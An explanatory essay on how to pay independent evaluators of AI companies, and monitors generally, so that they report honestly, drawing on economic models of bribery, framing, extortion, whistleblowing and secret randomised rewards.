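# Paying Independent AI Monitors to Report Honestly and Resist Collusion

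## Who monitors whom, and why reports go wrong

A monitor is a person or body that observes an organisation and reports on it to people who cannot see inside. Financial auditors report to shareholders on company accounts, inspectors report to regulators on factories, and specialist evaluators have begun to report to governments and the public on the safety of AI systems. The people who rely on these reports usually cannot check them, and the organisation may have good reasons to want a more favourable report. Since the 1980s economists have studied how to appoint and pay monitors so that honest reporting is also in their own interest.

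The monitor observes an organisation, the monitored party, on behalf of outsiders such as regulators, investors or the public. Economists call the outsiders the principal and the monitored party the agent. Much of the economic literature calls the monitor the supervisor.

Suppose an AI company is about to release a new model and claims that its safeguards stop the model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Outsiders cannot judge this claim from public information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, points out that many of the relevant details are confidential, often for good reason, and take expertise to interpret. So an outside evaluator gets access to the model before release, tries to defeat the safeguards, and writes a report. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers,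 says such assessments are meant to confirm evaluations or claims about safety capabilities and mitigations. The evaluator in this example is imaginary, and so are its fees and success rates.

### Three failures

An evaluator may not look hard for problems, because serious testing takes skilled people, computing power and weeks of work. It can instead try a few dozen standard prompts, watch the model refuse them, and write that it found no way past the safeguards. Such a report can mislead even if every sentence in it is true and nobody bribed the evaluator.

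The evaluator may also find a way past the safeguards and hide it, either by leaving it out of the report or by describing a serious hole as a minor one. If the company offers something in return, even tacitly, the two are colluding to mislead outsiders for their joint benefit.

The evaluator may also report a hole that it never saw, which economists call framing. It could do this to collect a reward from the outsiders or to make the company pay it to drop the report. Framing becomes a practical concern once outsiders start to pay for bad news, though it seems far-fetched while the company controls the evaluator's pay.

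Idleness, bribery and framing all make reports less informative to outsiders. Suppose outsiders think there is a 20% chance that the safeguards have a serious hole, and that a diligent evaluator would find such a hole 80% of the time. A clean report from an evaluator that is certainly diligent and honest lowers that chance to about 5%. If there is an even chance that the evaluator would have written a clean report whatever the truth, the same report lowers it only to about 13%. The result is the same whether the unreliable evaluator is idle or bribed, because outsiders see an identical report. Framing makes adverse reports less reliable. If an honest evaluator never raises a false alarm, its adverse report proves that there is a hole. But if the evaluator invents a hole one time in ten when it has found nothing, an adverse report means a real hole only about two times in three.

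The remedies differ, though. More money for testing time helps with an idle evaluator but not with a bought one. Cutting the evaluator's financial ties to the company removes a motive for hiding findings but doesn't make an idle evaluator work harder. Some remedies also work against each other. Khalil, Lawarree and Yun (2010), in *Bribery versus extortion*, argue that rewards large enough to stop supervisors from taking bribes also give them a reason to extort. They consider extortion worse because a bribe at least penalises the party that misbehaved, whereas extortion penalises a party that behaved well and so discourages good behaviour. In their analysis, it can be best to tolerate some bribery, but never extortion.

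This ranking may not carry over to AI. A bribe that hides a flaw in the safeguards may well be expensive for the company, but that expense does not protect the people the flaw endangers.

### Hard evidence and soft information

Whether a pay scheme invites framing depends largely on what the monitor can prove. A monitor can hide hard evidence but cannot forge it. *Monitoring and Collusion with “Soft” Information* (Baliga, 1999) describes such evidence as "verifiable but hideable". Soft information is a judgement or observation that outsiders cannot verify. *A Re-examination of Collusion under Hard and Soft Information* gives the results of an experiment as an example of hard information and a subjective assessment or belief as an example of soft information.

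In the AI example, hard evidence would be a record of the exact prompts that got past the safeguards. A regulator with access to the same model can enter those prompts and watch the safeguards fail. Soft information would be the evaluator's conclusion, after interviewing the company's staff, that the safety team could not in practice stop a launch the executives wanted. The regulator has no test to rerun in that case, so it can only decide whether to believe the evaluator.

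The outsiders could offer the evaluator $50,000 for each serious weakness it reports. This is sensible for the prompts, because the evaluator cannot collect without a working attack. It therefore has a reason to search harder and disclose what it finds, as long as the reward exceeds what the company would pay for silence, a condition the economist Jean Tirole worked out in 1986. The offer is a bad one for the interviews, because the evaluator can earn $50,000 by calling the safety team weak, whether or not it believes this. Baliga identifies this flaw in the standard reward scheme. When information is soft, a supervisor who has learned nothing can claim to have learned something and take the reward.

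Baliga proposes a theoretical solution to the problem, which is to cross-check two reports. The supervisor and the agent each tell the principal what the supervisor learned. If their reports differ, neither gets any money. If both report information the agent would rather hide, the supervisor gets a reward. If both report that the supervisor learned nothing, the agent gets the better price for its work. In this model, honest reporting is an equilibrium that survives collusion, and it costs the principal no more than if the supervisor had hard evidence. However, the agent must know what the supervisor saw, and the principal must control the agent's income. An AI company may well know what its evaluator found, but regulators do not pay the company for its products, so they would need another incentive, such as a licence or a fine.

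Whether evidence is hard or soft also depends on circumstances. Baliga repeats a story from Melville Dalton's *Men Who Manage* (1959), in which chemists at an industrial plant took daily samples of a solution and reported that it met the ideal, when it was about three times the ideal strength. A laboratory measurement is hard evidence only to the extent that outsiders can repeat it. The same is true of a test score from an AI model that nobody else can access, or that the company has since changed.

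A report that finds no flaws is harder to verify than one that includes a working attack, because failed attacks don't prove that the safeguards are sound. The evaluator can share logs of what it tried as some evidence of effort, but the conclusion still rests on its judgement. Outsiders who want to pay for accurate clean reports therefore have to wait for later events to test them or pay for a second evaluation.

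### What the company can offer

A side payment is anything of value that the monitored party gives the monitor outside the official contract. Its effect depends mainly on whether it is conditional on the report's findings. Suppose an evaluator earns a fixed fee of $300,000. If the company adds a $30,000 gift whatever the report contains, the evaluator still earns as much for an honest adverse report as for a clean one. If the company gives the $30,000 only for a clean report, an honest adverse report costs the evaluator $30,000. The unconditional gift can still do harm, because the evaluator may feel grateful or hope for another gift next year, but these effects are weaker and less certain.

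The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) treats an auditor as no longer independent if it takes a contingent fee from a company it audits. A letter from the SEC's *Office of the Chief Accountant* (2004) restates that a fee is contingent if it is due only when the work reaches a specified finding or result, or if its amount otherwise depends on that finding or result. For example, an audit firm might take 30% of the tax its advice saves a client. The letter also covers unwritten deals, down to "a wink and a nod", and warns about bonuses that the client decides on freely after the work is over. Such a bonus may fall outside the formal ban, but it gives the firm a reason to please the client, who can withhold the money if dissatisfied.

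AI evaluators have adopted similar rules. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out work whose pay depends on the outcome, and SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, makes the same commitment in its principles for model assessment. These rules address only the crudest case, because most of what a company can offer an evaluator is not part of the fee.

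Brundage and colleagues note that an auditor whose fee does not depend on the results may still believe that future work does. For example, if an evaluator expects a 90% chance of being rehired after a clean report and a 50% chance after an adverse one, and a contract brings $200,000 in profit, an honest adverse report costs it $80,000 in expected profit. This incentive exists even if nobody mentions it. Other fields often consider an audit firm's independence threatened once one client supplies 10% or 15% of its annual fees, but Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditors could stay under such a limit with so few frontier companies to audit. Consulting work creates the same incentive as a repeat contract, and the company can award it without changing the evaluation.

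Individual evaluators can have their own reasons to favor a company. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) lists later jobs at the company, shares in it, and bonuses tied to its financial performance. Shares can bias a report even if the evaluator and the company have no deal, because a report that delays a launch may lower the shares' value. Many people qualified to evaluate AI used to work at AI companies and still hold shares, which they often cannot sell quickly because the companies are private. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. They worry that a stricter rule would leave too few auditors.

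Access may be the most valuable thing an AI company can give an evaluator. An evaluator that cannot reach unreleased models has much less to report on, and Brundage and colleagues describe an implicit pressure on assessors to avoid findings that could cost them future access. Refusing company money does not remove this pressure. METR, a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents, is funded mainly by donations. It accepts no funding from AI companies and turns away donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It still relies on these companies for access and uses "significant free tokens" from them (tokens are the units in which companies meter the use of a model). This is not evidence of a deal, but the companies can withdraw both the tokens and the access, and a donor cannot easily replace the access.

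The influence of friendship is harder to identify. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on dedicated evaluations of frontier AI safety, so evaluators and company staff are likely to know each other, and familiarity can make evaluators more lenient even when nothing is exchanged. Financial auditing uses cooling-off periods between jobs partly for this reason.

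### When the company hires its own monitor

Auditee-pays is an arrangement in which the monitored party chooses and pays its own monitor. The power to choose may matter as much as the payment. If ten honest evaluators differ in how severe a weakness must be before they call it serious, a company that is free to choose among them will tend to hire the most lenient, even if the fee is fixed. Outsiders then get systematically lenient reports although nobody has taken a bribe, and the stricter evaluators lose business until they relax their standards or close.

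Philanthropists pay for part of today's AI evaluation and AI companies pay for part, under contracts negotiated case by case. Under several American proposals, developers would normally pay the private bodies that certify them and would typically select those bodies too, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

One argument for having the company pay is that it creates the risk and can afford to. Apollo Research asks the parties it works for to pay a fair market fee, because it thinks evaluators deserve proper pay and the field is not yet at a stage where other mechanisms may be promising. Koivula and Tlaie, who oppose direct payment, concede that philanthropic money is unpredictable and too scarce to support the field as it grows. The company could pay without choosing its evaluator, by contributing to a common fund and leaving the choice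 to someone else. Researchers tested a similar reform with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, where they changed who chose, paid and checked the auditor.

### The available instruments

Outsiders have several instruments for making reports more honest, and most of them suit one failure better than another.

| Instrument | In the AI example | Failures it addresses | Main weakness |
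|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for findings | Outsiders pay for each hole the evaluator reports | Not looking, hiding | Invites framing if the finding is soft |
| Penalties for misses | The evaluator loses money or its licence if a hole surfaces after a clean report | Not looking, hiding | Works only if the hole surfaces; may encourage needless warnings |
| Random assignment | A regulator draws the evaluator by lot from an approved list | Hiding | Needs a large pool of evaluators; does not make an idle one work |
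| Back-checks | A second team repeats some of the tests without notice | All three | Cannot re-measure a judgement; the second team needs honest pay too |
| A different payer | An insurer, a regulator or a common fund hires and pays the evaluator | Hiding | The company still controls access and future jobs |
| Publication rights | The contract lets the evaluator publish unfavourable results | Suppression by the company | No use if the evaluator prefers to stay silent |

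Publication rights address a problem that the other instruments miss. Even when an evaluator investigates thoroughly and reports honestly, outsiders may never read the result if the contract gives the company a redaction right, the power to remove material from the published version. Some such power is reasonable, since the report may contain trade secrets or instructions that would help someone cause harm. SecureBio shows AI developers its reports in advance so that they can point out confidential business information, but does not let them redact results to conceal poor performance or unfavourable findings. When SecureBio does redact a report, it indicates whether the removed material affects its conclusions. The difficult cases will be those in which the same paragraph is both a trade secret and an unfavourable finding, and there it matters a good deal who makes the final decision.

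## Tirole's model: a reward large enough to outbid a bribe

Jean Tirole's 1986 article *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* introduced what became the standard economic model of a monitor that can be bribed to hide evidence. Economists had already asked why regulated industries so often win over their regulators, but Leppamaki (1997), in *An Economic Theory of Collusion, Blackmail and Whistle-Blowing in Organisations*, credits Tirole with starting research on how to design organisations with the risk of such collusion in mind. Tirole's solution is to pay the monitor at least as much for evidence as the monitored party would pay to hide it.

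### Who knows what, and who moves when

In the 1986 model, an owner hires a worker to produce something and a supervisor to watch the worker. Output depends on how easy the job is and how hard the worker tries, but the owner sees only the output. A worker with an easy job can therefore work less and claim the job was hard. The supervisor sometimes finds proof that the job was easy, which saves the owner from paying for effort the worker never made.

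Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, moved the model to regulation. Congress takes the place of the outsiders, a regulatory agency is the monitor, and a monopoly is the monitored party. The monopoly's technology is either efficient or inefficient, and events run in this order:

1. The firm learns which technology it has. The agency finds proof of the truth with a fixed probability and otherwise finds nothing. The firm knows what the agency found.
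2. Congress, which sees neither the technology nor the agency's findings, sets the pay of both.
3. The firm and the agency may agree on a side payment.
4. The agency reports, and the firm decides how hard to work at cutting its costs.
5. Congress pays both of them according to the report and the costs.

In the 1986 version everyone signs the official contracts before learning anything. Laffont and Tirole find that most of their results hold either way.

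The agency's evidence is hard, so it can't invent proof. It can lie only by hiding proof it has found and claiming that the search failed. The firm will pay for that lie only when the proof would hurt it. An efficient firm wants to pass for an inefficient one because Congress then pays it as if its costs were high, while an inefficient firm has nothing to hide. Likewise, in the AI example, a company would pay an evaluator to hide a hole in its safeguards but has no reason to pay if the evaluator found none.

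### The constraint that collusion adds

If side payments were impossible, a flat fee would be enough, because the monitor would gain nothing by lying. The possibility of collusion adds a condition to the contract, which economists call the coalition incentive constraint. Write B for what an adverse report costs the firm, s₁ for the monitor's pay when it shows adverse evidence, and s₀ for its pay when it reports finding nothing. Moving money to the monitor in secret is wasteful, so the firm has to spend 1 + λ for each unit of value that reaches the monitor. Laffont and Tirole's condition is then

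(1 + λ) × (s₁ − s₀) ≥ B.

The left side is what the firm must spend to compensate the monitor for the reward it loses by staying silent. The right side is what that silence is worth to the firm. A contract that meets this condition is collusion-proof, meaning no side payment leaves both parties better off than honest reporting would.

Suppose an adverse report costs the firm 100, and secrecy and mistrust waste 40% of any bribe (λ is two thirds). If the firm spends 100 on a bribe, the monitor receives only 60. If the outsiders offer a reward of 50 for hard evidence, a bribe can still benefit both the firm and the monitor. The firm can spend 90, so that the monitor receives 54 instead of 50 and the firm saves 10. If the reward is 60, the firm would have to spend 100 to match it and would gain nothing from the bribe.

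The monitor's fixed fee appears in both s₁ and s₀ and cancels out, so doubling it does nothing to stop a bribe in this model. A higher fee could help, though, if a dishonest monitor risked losing a well-paid position.

The required reward rises in proportion to the stakes and falls as bribes become more wasteful:

| Cost of an adverse report to the firm | No waste | 40% of the bribe wasted | 80% wasted |
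|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| 100 | 100 | 60 | 20 |
| 200 | 200 | 120 | 40 |

Laffont and Tirole trace the waste to several causes. A cash bribe exposes both sides to prosecution. Lavish entertainment is worth less to an official than it costs, and many officials dislike acting against the public interest. Laws against bribery therefore make honest reporting cheaper, even if they catch few people. If stricter enforcement raised the waste from 40% to 80%, the reward in the table for a stake of 100 would fall from 60 to 20.

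The outsiders pay the reward only when the monitor finds something. With the earlier figures for the AI evaluator, a 20% chance of a serious hole and an 80% chance of finding it, they would pay 60 in 16% of evaluations, or 9.6 on average. If they sign the contract before anyone knows whether there is a hole, they can try to recover the 9.6 by lowering the fixed fee. But a monitor that dislikes risk will want extra pay for bearing it, and an evaluator with salaries to pay may be unable to accept a lower fee. In Laffont and Tirole's order of moves, the monitor must earn its normal income even when it finds nothing, so the outsiders pay the whole reward on top of that income.

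In equilibrium the firm never pays a bribe, because the official contract already outbids any bribe it would offer. The threat of bribery still affects how much everyone earns. Laffont and Tirole suggest that attempts at capture are only the "tip of the iceberg", and that the larger part is the rules organisations adopt to prevent capture. Finding few proven bribes in an industry is therefore weak evidence that outsiders can stop worrying about bribery.

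### Cheaper responses: lower stakes or some tolerated collusion

Outsiders can also reduce what the firm stands to lose from an honest report. In Laffont and Tirole's main result, Congress does this by changing the firm's contract. Under a fixed price, an efficient firm that poses as inefficient keeps all the money it saves, so it would pay a great deal to keep the agency quiet. If Congress reimburses costs instead, the firm gains nothing from the pose and has no reason to bribe the agency. Congress therefore moves partway towards reimbursement when the agency reports that it found nothing, even though the firm then works less hard to cut its costs. The efficient firm also earns less profit than it would if bribery were impossible.

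A comparable change for an AI company would be to answer an adverse report with a month's delay and a second test instead of a ban on release. If this lowered the report's cost to the company from 100 to 30, the required reward would fall from 60 to 18. The company would also have less reason to fix its safeguards before the evaluator arrived, and the outsiders may well care more about that than about the smaller reward.

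Dividing the work can also lower the stakes. In a 1994 model that Leppamaki describes, Laffont and David Martimort show that two regulators who each hold part of the information about a firm have less to sell than a single regulator who holds all of it. This may help little with AI releases. If one team tests for biological risks and another for hacking, and a problem in either area would stop the launch, a team that finds the only problem still holds a secret worth the full 100.

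Outsiders may also decide that stopping all collusion costs too much. Fred Kofman and Jacques Lawarrée studied an auditor who is probably honest. Leppamaki summarises their result as showing that, if honesty is likely enough, the owner does better to offer an ordinary contract and risk collusion. Suppose a hidden finding costs the outsiders 200 and the reward that prevents hiding is 60. Rewarding every monitor is then worthwhile only if more than 30% of monitors would otherwise take a bribe to hide the finding. If a hidden finding cost the public 6,000 instead, the threshold would fall to 1%, and few people could say with confidence that the share of corruptible evaluators is below that.

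### When nobody can enforce the bribe

Tirole assumes that the firm and the monitor can hold each other to their bargain. In practice no court will enforce a bribe, and either side can cheat. The monitor can take the money, then show the evidence anyway and collect the reward, or the firm can refuse to pay after the monitor has stayed silent. The assumption is cautious for outsiders, since a contract that defeats an enforceable bribe also defeats the same bribe when the parties cannot trust each other. But it may make the reward larger than necessary. If the monitor thinks there is only an even chance that the firm will keep its promise, a promised bribe of 60 is worth 30 to the monitor, and a reward of 30 is enough.

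A monitor that keeps its evidence after taking a bribe can also demand more money. *Corruption and optimal law enforcement* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2001) gives the example of a health inspector who takes a restaurant owner's money and then threatens to report the violation anyway. An owner who expects this will not pay. But the inspector can reassure the owner by handing over the evidence or agreeing not to gather any, and an inspector who hopes for bribes from other restaurants has a reputation to protect. An AI evaluator that ran its tests on the company's own computers and kept no copy of the logs would be much like the inspector who hands over the evidence. Requiring evaluators to keep their own records would make such bargains harder to trust.

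Some collusion needs no enforceable promise. Parties who contract with each other repeatedly can collude tacitly, because each can punish the other by ending the relationship. In a 1995 model by Daron Acemoglu, which Leppamaki also reviews, an auditor hides information simply because the manager can fire him.

Leppamaki studies people who collude by exchanging favours. Two employees who each know something damaging about the other can both keep quiet without moving any money. No value is lost in this exchange, so the required reward in the worked example rises from 60 to 100. The employees can make this trade only if the owner asks each to report on the other. If only the supervisor reports, the worker has no silence to offer in return. Leppamaki shows that the owner is sometimes better off ignoring what the worker knows about the supervisor. A regulator that let AI companies formally rate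 their evaluators would run the same risk, since an evaluator could earn a flattering rating by writing a lenient report.

Mistrust lowers the reward outsiders need to offer, while favours and long relationships raise it. The 40% in the example is an assumption, and none of these models provides a way to measure the true figure for a given company and its evaluator.

### Rewards that pay for false accusations

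Tirole assumes that the monitor cannot forge evidence, which rules out framing and extortion. If it could, the reward would encourage both, and this is the main objection to the scheme. The monitor might still threaten to suppress proof that favours the firm, but it would gain nothing by carrying out the threat, because it earns no reward for reporting that it found nothing. Laffont and Tirole make a similar point about an agency that threatens to bury evidence unless the consumers who want it revealed pay. When the time came to report, the agency would rather have the reward. The exception is an agency that deals with many groups and is willing to lose money once to build a reputation for toughness.

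The reward in the worked example backfires without hard evidence. Suppose the monitor can forge an adverse report that outsiders will believe, and a false report also costs the firm 100. With a reward of 30, the monitor can extort money from an innocent firm by threatening to file a false report. The threat is credible because the monitor earns 30 by carrying it out, and the firm can get up to 60 to the monitor to stop it. With a reward of 60, which is just large enough to prevent bribes, the firm can't offer the monitor more than that, so the monitor frames the firm and collects the reward.

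Polinsky and Shavell measure the damage by the loss of deterrence. In their numerical example, the fine for an offence is $10,000 and the state detects 11% of offenders, so with honest enforcers an offence costs the offender $1,100 on average. Corrupt enforcers settle for bribes of $7,000, which lowers the average cost to $770. They can also extort $7,000 from innocent people, who face a 3.3% chance of this and so lose $231 on average. Offending then costs only $539 more than behaving well, less than half the $1,100 difference under honest enforcement. These figures assume that the state pays no rewards. Adding a reward raises the payments that enforcers demand from innocent people, because an enforcer who settles gives up the reward.

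Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the best reward may be relatively low where framing is the greater danger and relatively high where bribery is. They would set the penalties for bribery and framing as high as possible. In their basic model, they would leave extortion unpunished, because an enforcer who faces a penalty for extortion may frame the victim instead, which is worse. They accept that other assumptions could justify punishing extortion.

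Their scheme needs someone honest to catch corrupt enforcers and punish them. In *Bribery vs. extortion*, an earlier version of the article that ranks extortion as worse than bribery, Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun (2008) ask what outsiders can do when nobody honest is available. In their model, a supervisor cannot forge evidence alone but can with the agent's help. For example, a police officer cannot create a tainted blood sample, but an officer and a drunk driver can work together to swap the driver's sample for a clean one. Similarly, an AI company could help an evaluator produce a favourable result by supplying a specially prepared version of the model.

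To stop this kind of forgery, the outsiders have to reward the supervisor for admitting that the evidence was inconclusive. But that reward lets a supervisor with genuine proof that the agent did well credibly threaten to hide it, report an inconclusive result and collect the reward. This is why Khalil and colleagues find that outsiders may have to tolerate some bribery when the supervisor and agent can forge evidence together, whereas bribery is worth preventing when they cannot.

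The same analysis predicts that extortion will be a more serious problem when the agent bargains well. Paying a large bribe is itself a punishment, so an agent who bargains weakly needs less additional deterrence, and the outsiders can offer smaller rewards. An agent who bargains well pays only small bribes, so the rewards must be larger, and larger rewards make extortion more tempting. A large AI company facing a small evaluator probably bargains well, but it may also have good alternatives, which make extortion less of a problem.

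### Paying one side to expose the deal

Rewards can also go to a party that reveals the collusion itself. Felli and Hortala-Vallve (2016), in *Collusion, blackmail and whistle-blowing*, analyse this in a hierarchy like Tirole's, where one party to the side deal knows less than the other. A reward for whistleblowing gives the less informed party a reason to leave the deal and report it. Because the better informed party expects this, it has less reason to make the deal.

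Suppose the outsiders offer 70 to whichever party first proves that a bribe took place. A monitor that accepts 60 for its silence can then report the bribe and collect the 70 as well. The company can foresee this, so it doesn't offer the bribe. If the offer works, the outsiders never have to pay it, whereas they must pay Tirole's reward every time a monitor finds something. Leppamaki reaches a similar conclusion in a separate model, where whistleblowing leaves the owner strictly better off than a collusion-proof contract does. Under conditions he considers reasonable, whistleblowing can eliminate the cost of collusion.

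A company and an evaluator could abuse this scheme by staging a bribe and sharing the 70, unless the outsiders fund it with a fine on the other party. Either side could also use its proof of a real bribe to blackmail the other. Felli and Hortala-Vallve acknowledge this danger and argue that outsiders can remove it by designing the reward carefully. Leppamaki's model of blackmail suggests that the reward also affects the price of silence, because the victim must pay enough to keep the blackmailer from taking the money and revealing the secret anyway.

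The more serious limitation for AI evaluators is that whistleblowing requires a deal that someone can prove. A bribe paid by bank transfer leaves a record, but an evaluator that softens a report because it hopes for next year's contract has made no agreement, so neither side has anything to take to a regulator.

### An adverse finding worth billions

Suppose an adverse finding would delay a major AI release and cost the company $2 billion. If 40% of any bribe is wasted, the collusion-proof reward is $1.2 billion, which is 4,000 times the $300,000 fee in the earlier example. With a 16% chance of a finding, the outsiders would pay an average of $192 million per evaluation. Donors and regulators are unlikely to set aside that much for each release.

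However, the formula probably overstates the bribe, because it assumes that the same share is wasted whatever the size of the payment. A company would find it harder to hide $1.2 billion than $12,000, since accountants, tax authorities and colleagues would notice if a small nonprofit or its staff suddenly became rich. If 99% of such a bribe went to waste, the required reward would be $20 million. The real limit may be how much a company can pass on unnoticed through jobs, shares and consulting contracts, which could still be millions of dollars for a senior evaluator.

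Large rewards also make the evidence less reliable. Once the evaluator has shown a working attack, someone still has to judge whether the hole is serious. If $20 million depends on that judgment, the evaluator has a strong reason to describe a minor weakness as a grave one, and the company has an equally strong reason to contest every finding. Even the hard evidence becomes less trustworthy, because an engineer at the company could leave a hole open, tell the evaluator where to look and share the reward.

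Outsiders could reduce the penalty a company faces after an adverse report, but a small enough penalty would no longer persuade the company to delay a profitable release. They could also make side payments harder to conceal or, as the economists Juan Ortner and Sylvain Chassang propose, keep the company uncertain about how much the evaluator will earn for an adverse report.

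## Ortner and Chassang's model: hiding the monitor's reward from the firm

In Tirole's model the firm knows what the monitor earns for an adverse report, so it can work out the smallest bribe that exceeds the reward. Ortner and Chassang (2018), in *Making Corruption Harder*, ask what happens if outsiders keep the reward secret from the firm. The outsiders draw each monitor's reward at random and tell only the monitor the result, so the firm has to guess how much to offer. The monitor may refuse a low bribe, and a high one may cost more than the firm gained by breaking the rules.

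The goal also differs from Tirole's, where the reward has to prevent the bribe. Ortner and Chassang's outsiders care about the violation itself, so they only need breaking the rules to be unprofitable for the firm once it includes the cost of the bribe.

### A worked example

Suppose a firm can gain 50 by breaking a safety rule, and being reported would cost it 100. The monitor always sees whether the firm broke the rule. After the violation, the firm makes the monitor one take-it-or-leave-it bribe offer, b, and the monitor accepts if b is more than it would earn by reporting.

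If the reward is fixed at 30 and the firm knows this, the firm offers the monitor slightly more than 30 and keeps almost 20 of its gain. The violation is profitable at any fixed reward below 50. At 50, the bribe would take up the whole gain, so the firm has no reason to break the rule. A firm that had already broken it would still pay the bribe, because the monitor's silence would then be worth 100 to it. A reward of 50 is therefore enough to deter the violation, although preventing the bribe would take 100.

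Now let the reward be secret, and write F(b) for the chance that it is at most b, which is also the chance that the monitor accepts an offer of b. The firm ends up with 50 − b if the monitor accepts and loses 50 if it refuses. On average it gets

F(b) × (50 − b) − (1 − F(b)) × 50 = F(b) × (100 − b) − 50.

The violation does not pay if this is zero or less for every possible offer, which means that F(b) can be at most 50/(100 − b). The cheapest scheme sets F(b) equal to that limit for every b between 0 and 50, since a lower F(b) would mean paying larger rewards than necessary. Half the monitors then get no reward, and the rest get something between 0 and 50. Every offer leaves the firm with nothing on average:

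| Bribe offered | Chance that the monitor accepts | Firm's result if it accepts | Firm's result if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 0 | 50% | 50 | −50 |
| 20 | 62.5% | 30 | −50 |
| 40 | 83.3% | 10 | −50 |
| Just above 50 | 100% | 0 | Does not arise |

The average reward is 50 × (1 − ln 2), or about 15.3, less than a third of the fixed reward. Ortner and Chassang derive a general formula that gives the same number, and they prove that no other distribution deters the violation more cheaply under these assumptions. A simpler scheme, which pays half the monitors 50 and the rest nothing, also works and costs 25 on average.

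In their model the reward is a wage, not a bounty, and the monitor loses it if the outsiders catch it lying. Its stake when it takes a bribe is therefore the wage multiplied by the chance of being caught. If the outsiders catch 10% of false reports, an average stake of 15.3 requires an average wage of 153, whereas a fixed wage would have to be 500. The outsiders pay these wages even when every firm behaves well.

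The two-level scheme resembles an undercover operation. Ortner and Chassang cite Operation Ampscam in New York City, in which police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them. A contractor who could not tell the officers from ordinary inspectors had to either risk arrest or offer a bribe large enough to tempt even an officer.

A larger penalty lowers the cost of the secret scheme but raises the cost of Tirole's reward. Suppose an AI company would save $100 million by neglecting its safeguards and lose $2 billion from an adverse report. A fixed reward would have to be $100 million to deter the neglect. Secret rewards would average only about $2.5 million, because a 5% chance that the evaluator refuses a bribe is enough to deter a company with so much to lose. About 95% of evaluators would get no reward, and the rest would get up to $100 million.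 If the company already believed that one evaluator in twenty would refuse any bribe on principle, the outsiders would not need to offer rewards.

### Monitors that already have secrets

Firms are usually unsure how honest a monitor is, and this uncertainty can make random rewards useless or harmful. Ortner and Chassang add to their model a private reason not to lie, such as a bad conscience, whose strength varies between monitors. If monitors with the fewest scruples are the most common and each higher level of scruples is rarer, random rewards are best for a given budget. If each higher level is more common than the one below, a fixed reward is best.

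For example, suppose a bribe exceeds the fixed reward by 50, so monitors who need a margin of less than 50 to overcome their scruples accept it. The outsiders then raise half the rewards by 20 and lower the other half by 20, which changes the margin to 30 or 70. If strong scruples are common, the share of monitors who accept might be 9% at a margin of 30, 25% at 50 and 49% at 70. Spreading the rewards then raises acceptance from 25% to 29%, the average of 9% and 49%. If weak scruples are common, the shares might be 55%, 71% and 84%, and the same change lowers acceptance from 71% to about 69%.

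Regulators can't observe how scrupulous monitors are, so Ortner and Chassang propose a test that uses only the monitors' reports, though their paper has no dataset of its own. They first show that comparing the number of reported violations before and after a policy change is uninformative, since reports can fall because firms behave better or because more monitors take bribes.

The test instead compares monitors who face different stakes under the same policy. Suppose monitors with low, medium and high stakes report violations in 2%, 5% and 12% of their inspections. Firms cannot see the stakes and so treat all three groups alike, which means the rates differ only because some groups refuse bribes more often. If some medium-stake monitors were moved in equal numbers to the low and high groups, and firms did not react, the average rate among those moved would rise from 5% to 7%, so the outsiders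 should spread the stakes further. If the high group reported violations in only 6% of inspections, that average would fall to 4%, and the outsiders should narrow the spread.

The test works for small changes, and after each one the regulator has to collect new data once firms have adjusted. It also depends on monitors responding only to what they themselves stand to gain or lose. A monitor that resents earning less than a colleague for the same work might become easier to bribe. Ortner and Chassang therefore suggest keeping pay the same and varying how closely outsiders check each monitor, which makes little difference to an honest one.

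### Proof of pay, haggling and false reports

The scheme fails if monitors can prove what they earn. In the worked example, a firm that could see each monitor's contract would offer just over the monitor's true reward. Its bribes would average about 15, and breaking the rule would earn it about 35. Unproven claims are less of a problem, because a monitor with a small reward has a reason to claim a large one. *Turning Bribes into Lemons* (Stapenhurst and Clausen, 2026) suggests giving people fake versions of their secret information, so that showing a document proves nothing. A regulator could in principle issue each monitor several contracts, only one of them valid, though lawyers and tax authorities might object.

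In an online appendix, Ortner and Chassang replace the single offer with more general bargaining and find that secret rewards still help when the firm has the upper hand. When the monitor bargains at least as well as the firm, it can demand the full 100 that its silence is worth, so the firm loses money on the violation even if the outsiders offer no reward.

The timing of the deal matters more. If the firm can approach the monitor before breaking the rule, it loses nothing when the monitor refuses, because it can simply comply. With the secret rewards from the worked example, the firm would offer almost nothing, half the monitors would accept, and the firm would break the rule in those cases. The appendix gives a formula for the best scheme in this situation. If a violation costs the outsiders 200, they should pay an average of about 45, which removes most of the saving over the fixed reward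 of 50, and still expect violations in about 2% of cases.

When the same firm and monitor meet every year, early deals are easier to make, and the firm can learn something about the monitor's reward from the offers the monitor has turned down. Ortner and Chassang think their original timing suits cases where contact is brief, as with environmental inspectors who rotate across many sites.

Ortner and Chassang allow for false accusations, some of which the outsiders detect. The possibility of false accusations limits how far a bounty can replace the wage. If outsiders catch 10% of false reports, an adverse report can pay at most about 11% more than a clean one. Otherwise, the monitor gains by accusing everyone. In the appendix, extortion of innocent firms weakens deterrence but does not change whether random rewards are better than fixed ones.

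### When a careful firm can still get a bad report

The analysis so far has assumed that a firm that obeys the rules has nothing to hide. But an AI company can do everything its regulator asks and still build a model with a serious flaw in its safeguards. Once the evaluator has found the flaw, the company's only remaining decision is whether to offer a bribe. In the $2 billion example, 95% of evaluators have no reward to lose, so a small bribe would usually succeed. Stapenhurst and Clausen criticize Ortner and Chassang's scheme for this reason, and add that the prospect of such bribes can weaken the firm's incentive to comply.

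Their own scheme gives secrets to both sides. For example, a developer stands to make £10 million from a hotel, and an auditor may find evidence that would stop it. The regulator gives each of them a secret random number between 0 and 1. If the auditor shows the evidence, the person with the higher number wins £10.1 million, but only if that number is at least double the other. Half the time nobody wins, so the average cost is £5.05 million. The obvious alternative, paying the auditor £10.1 million for the evidence, would cost twice as much.

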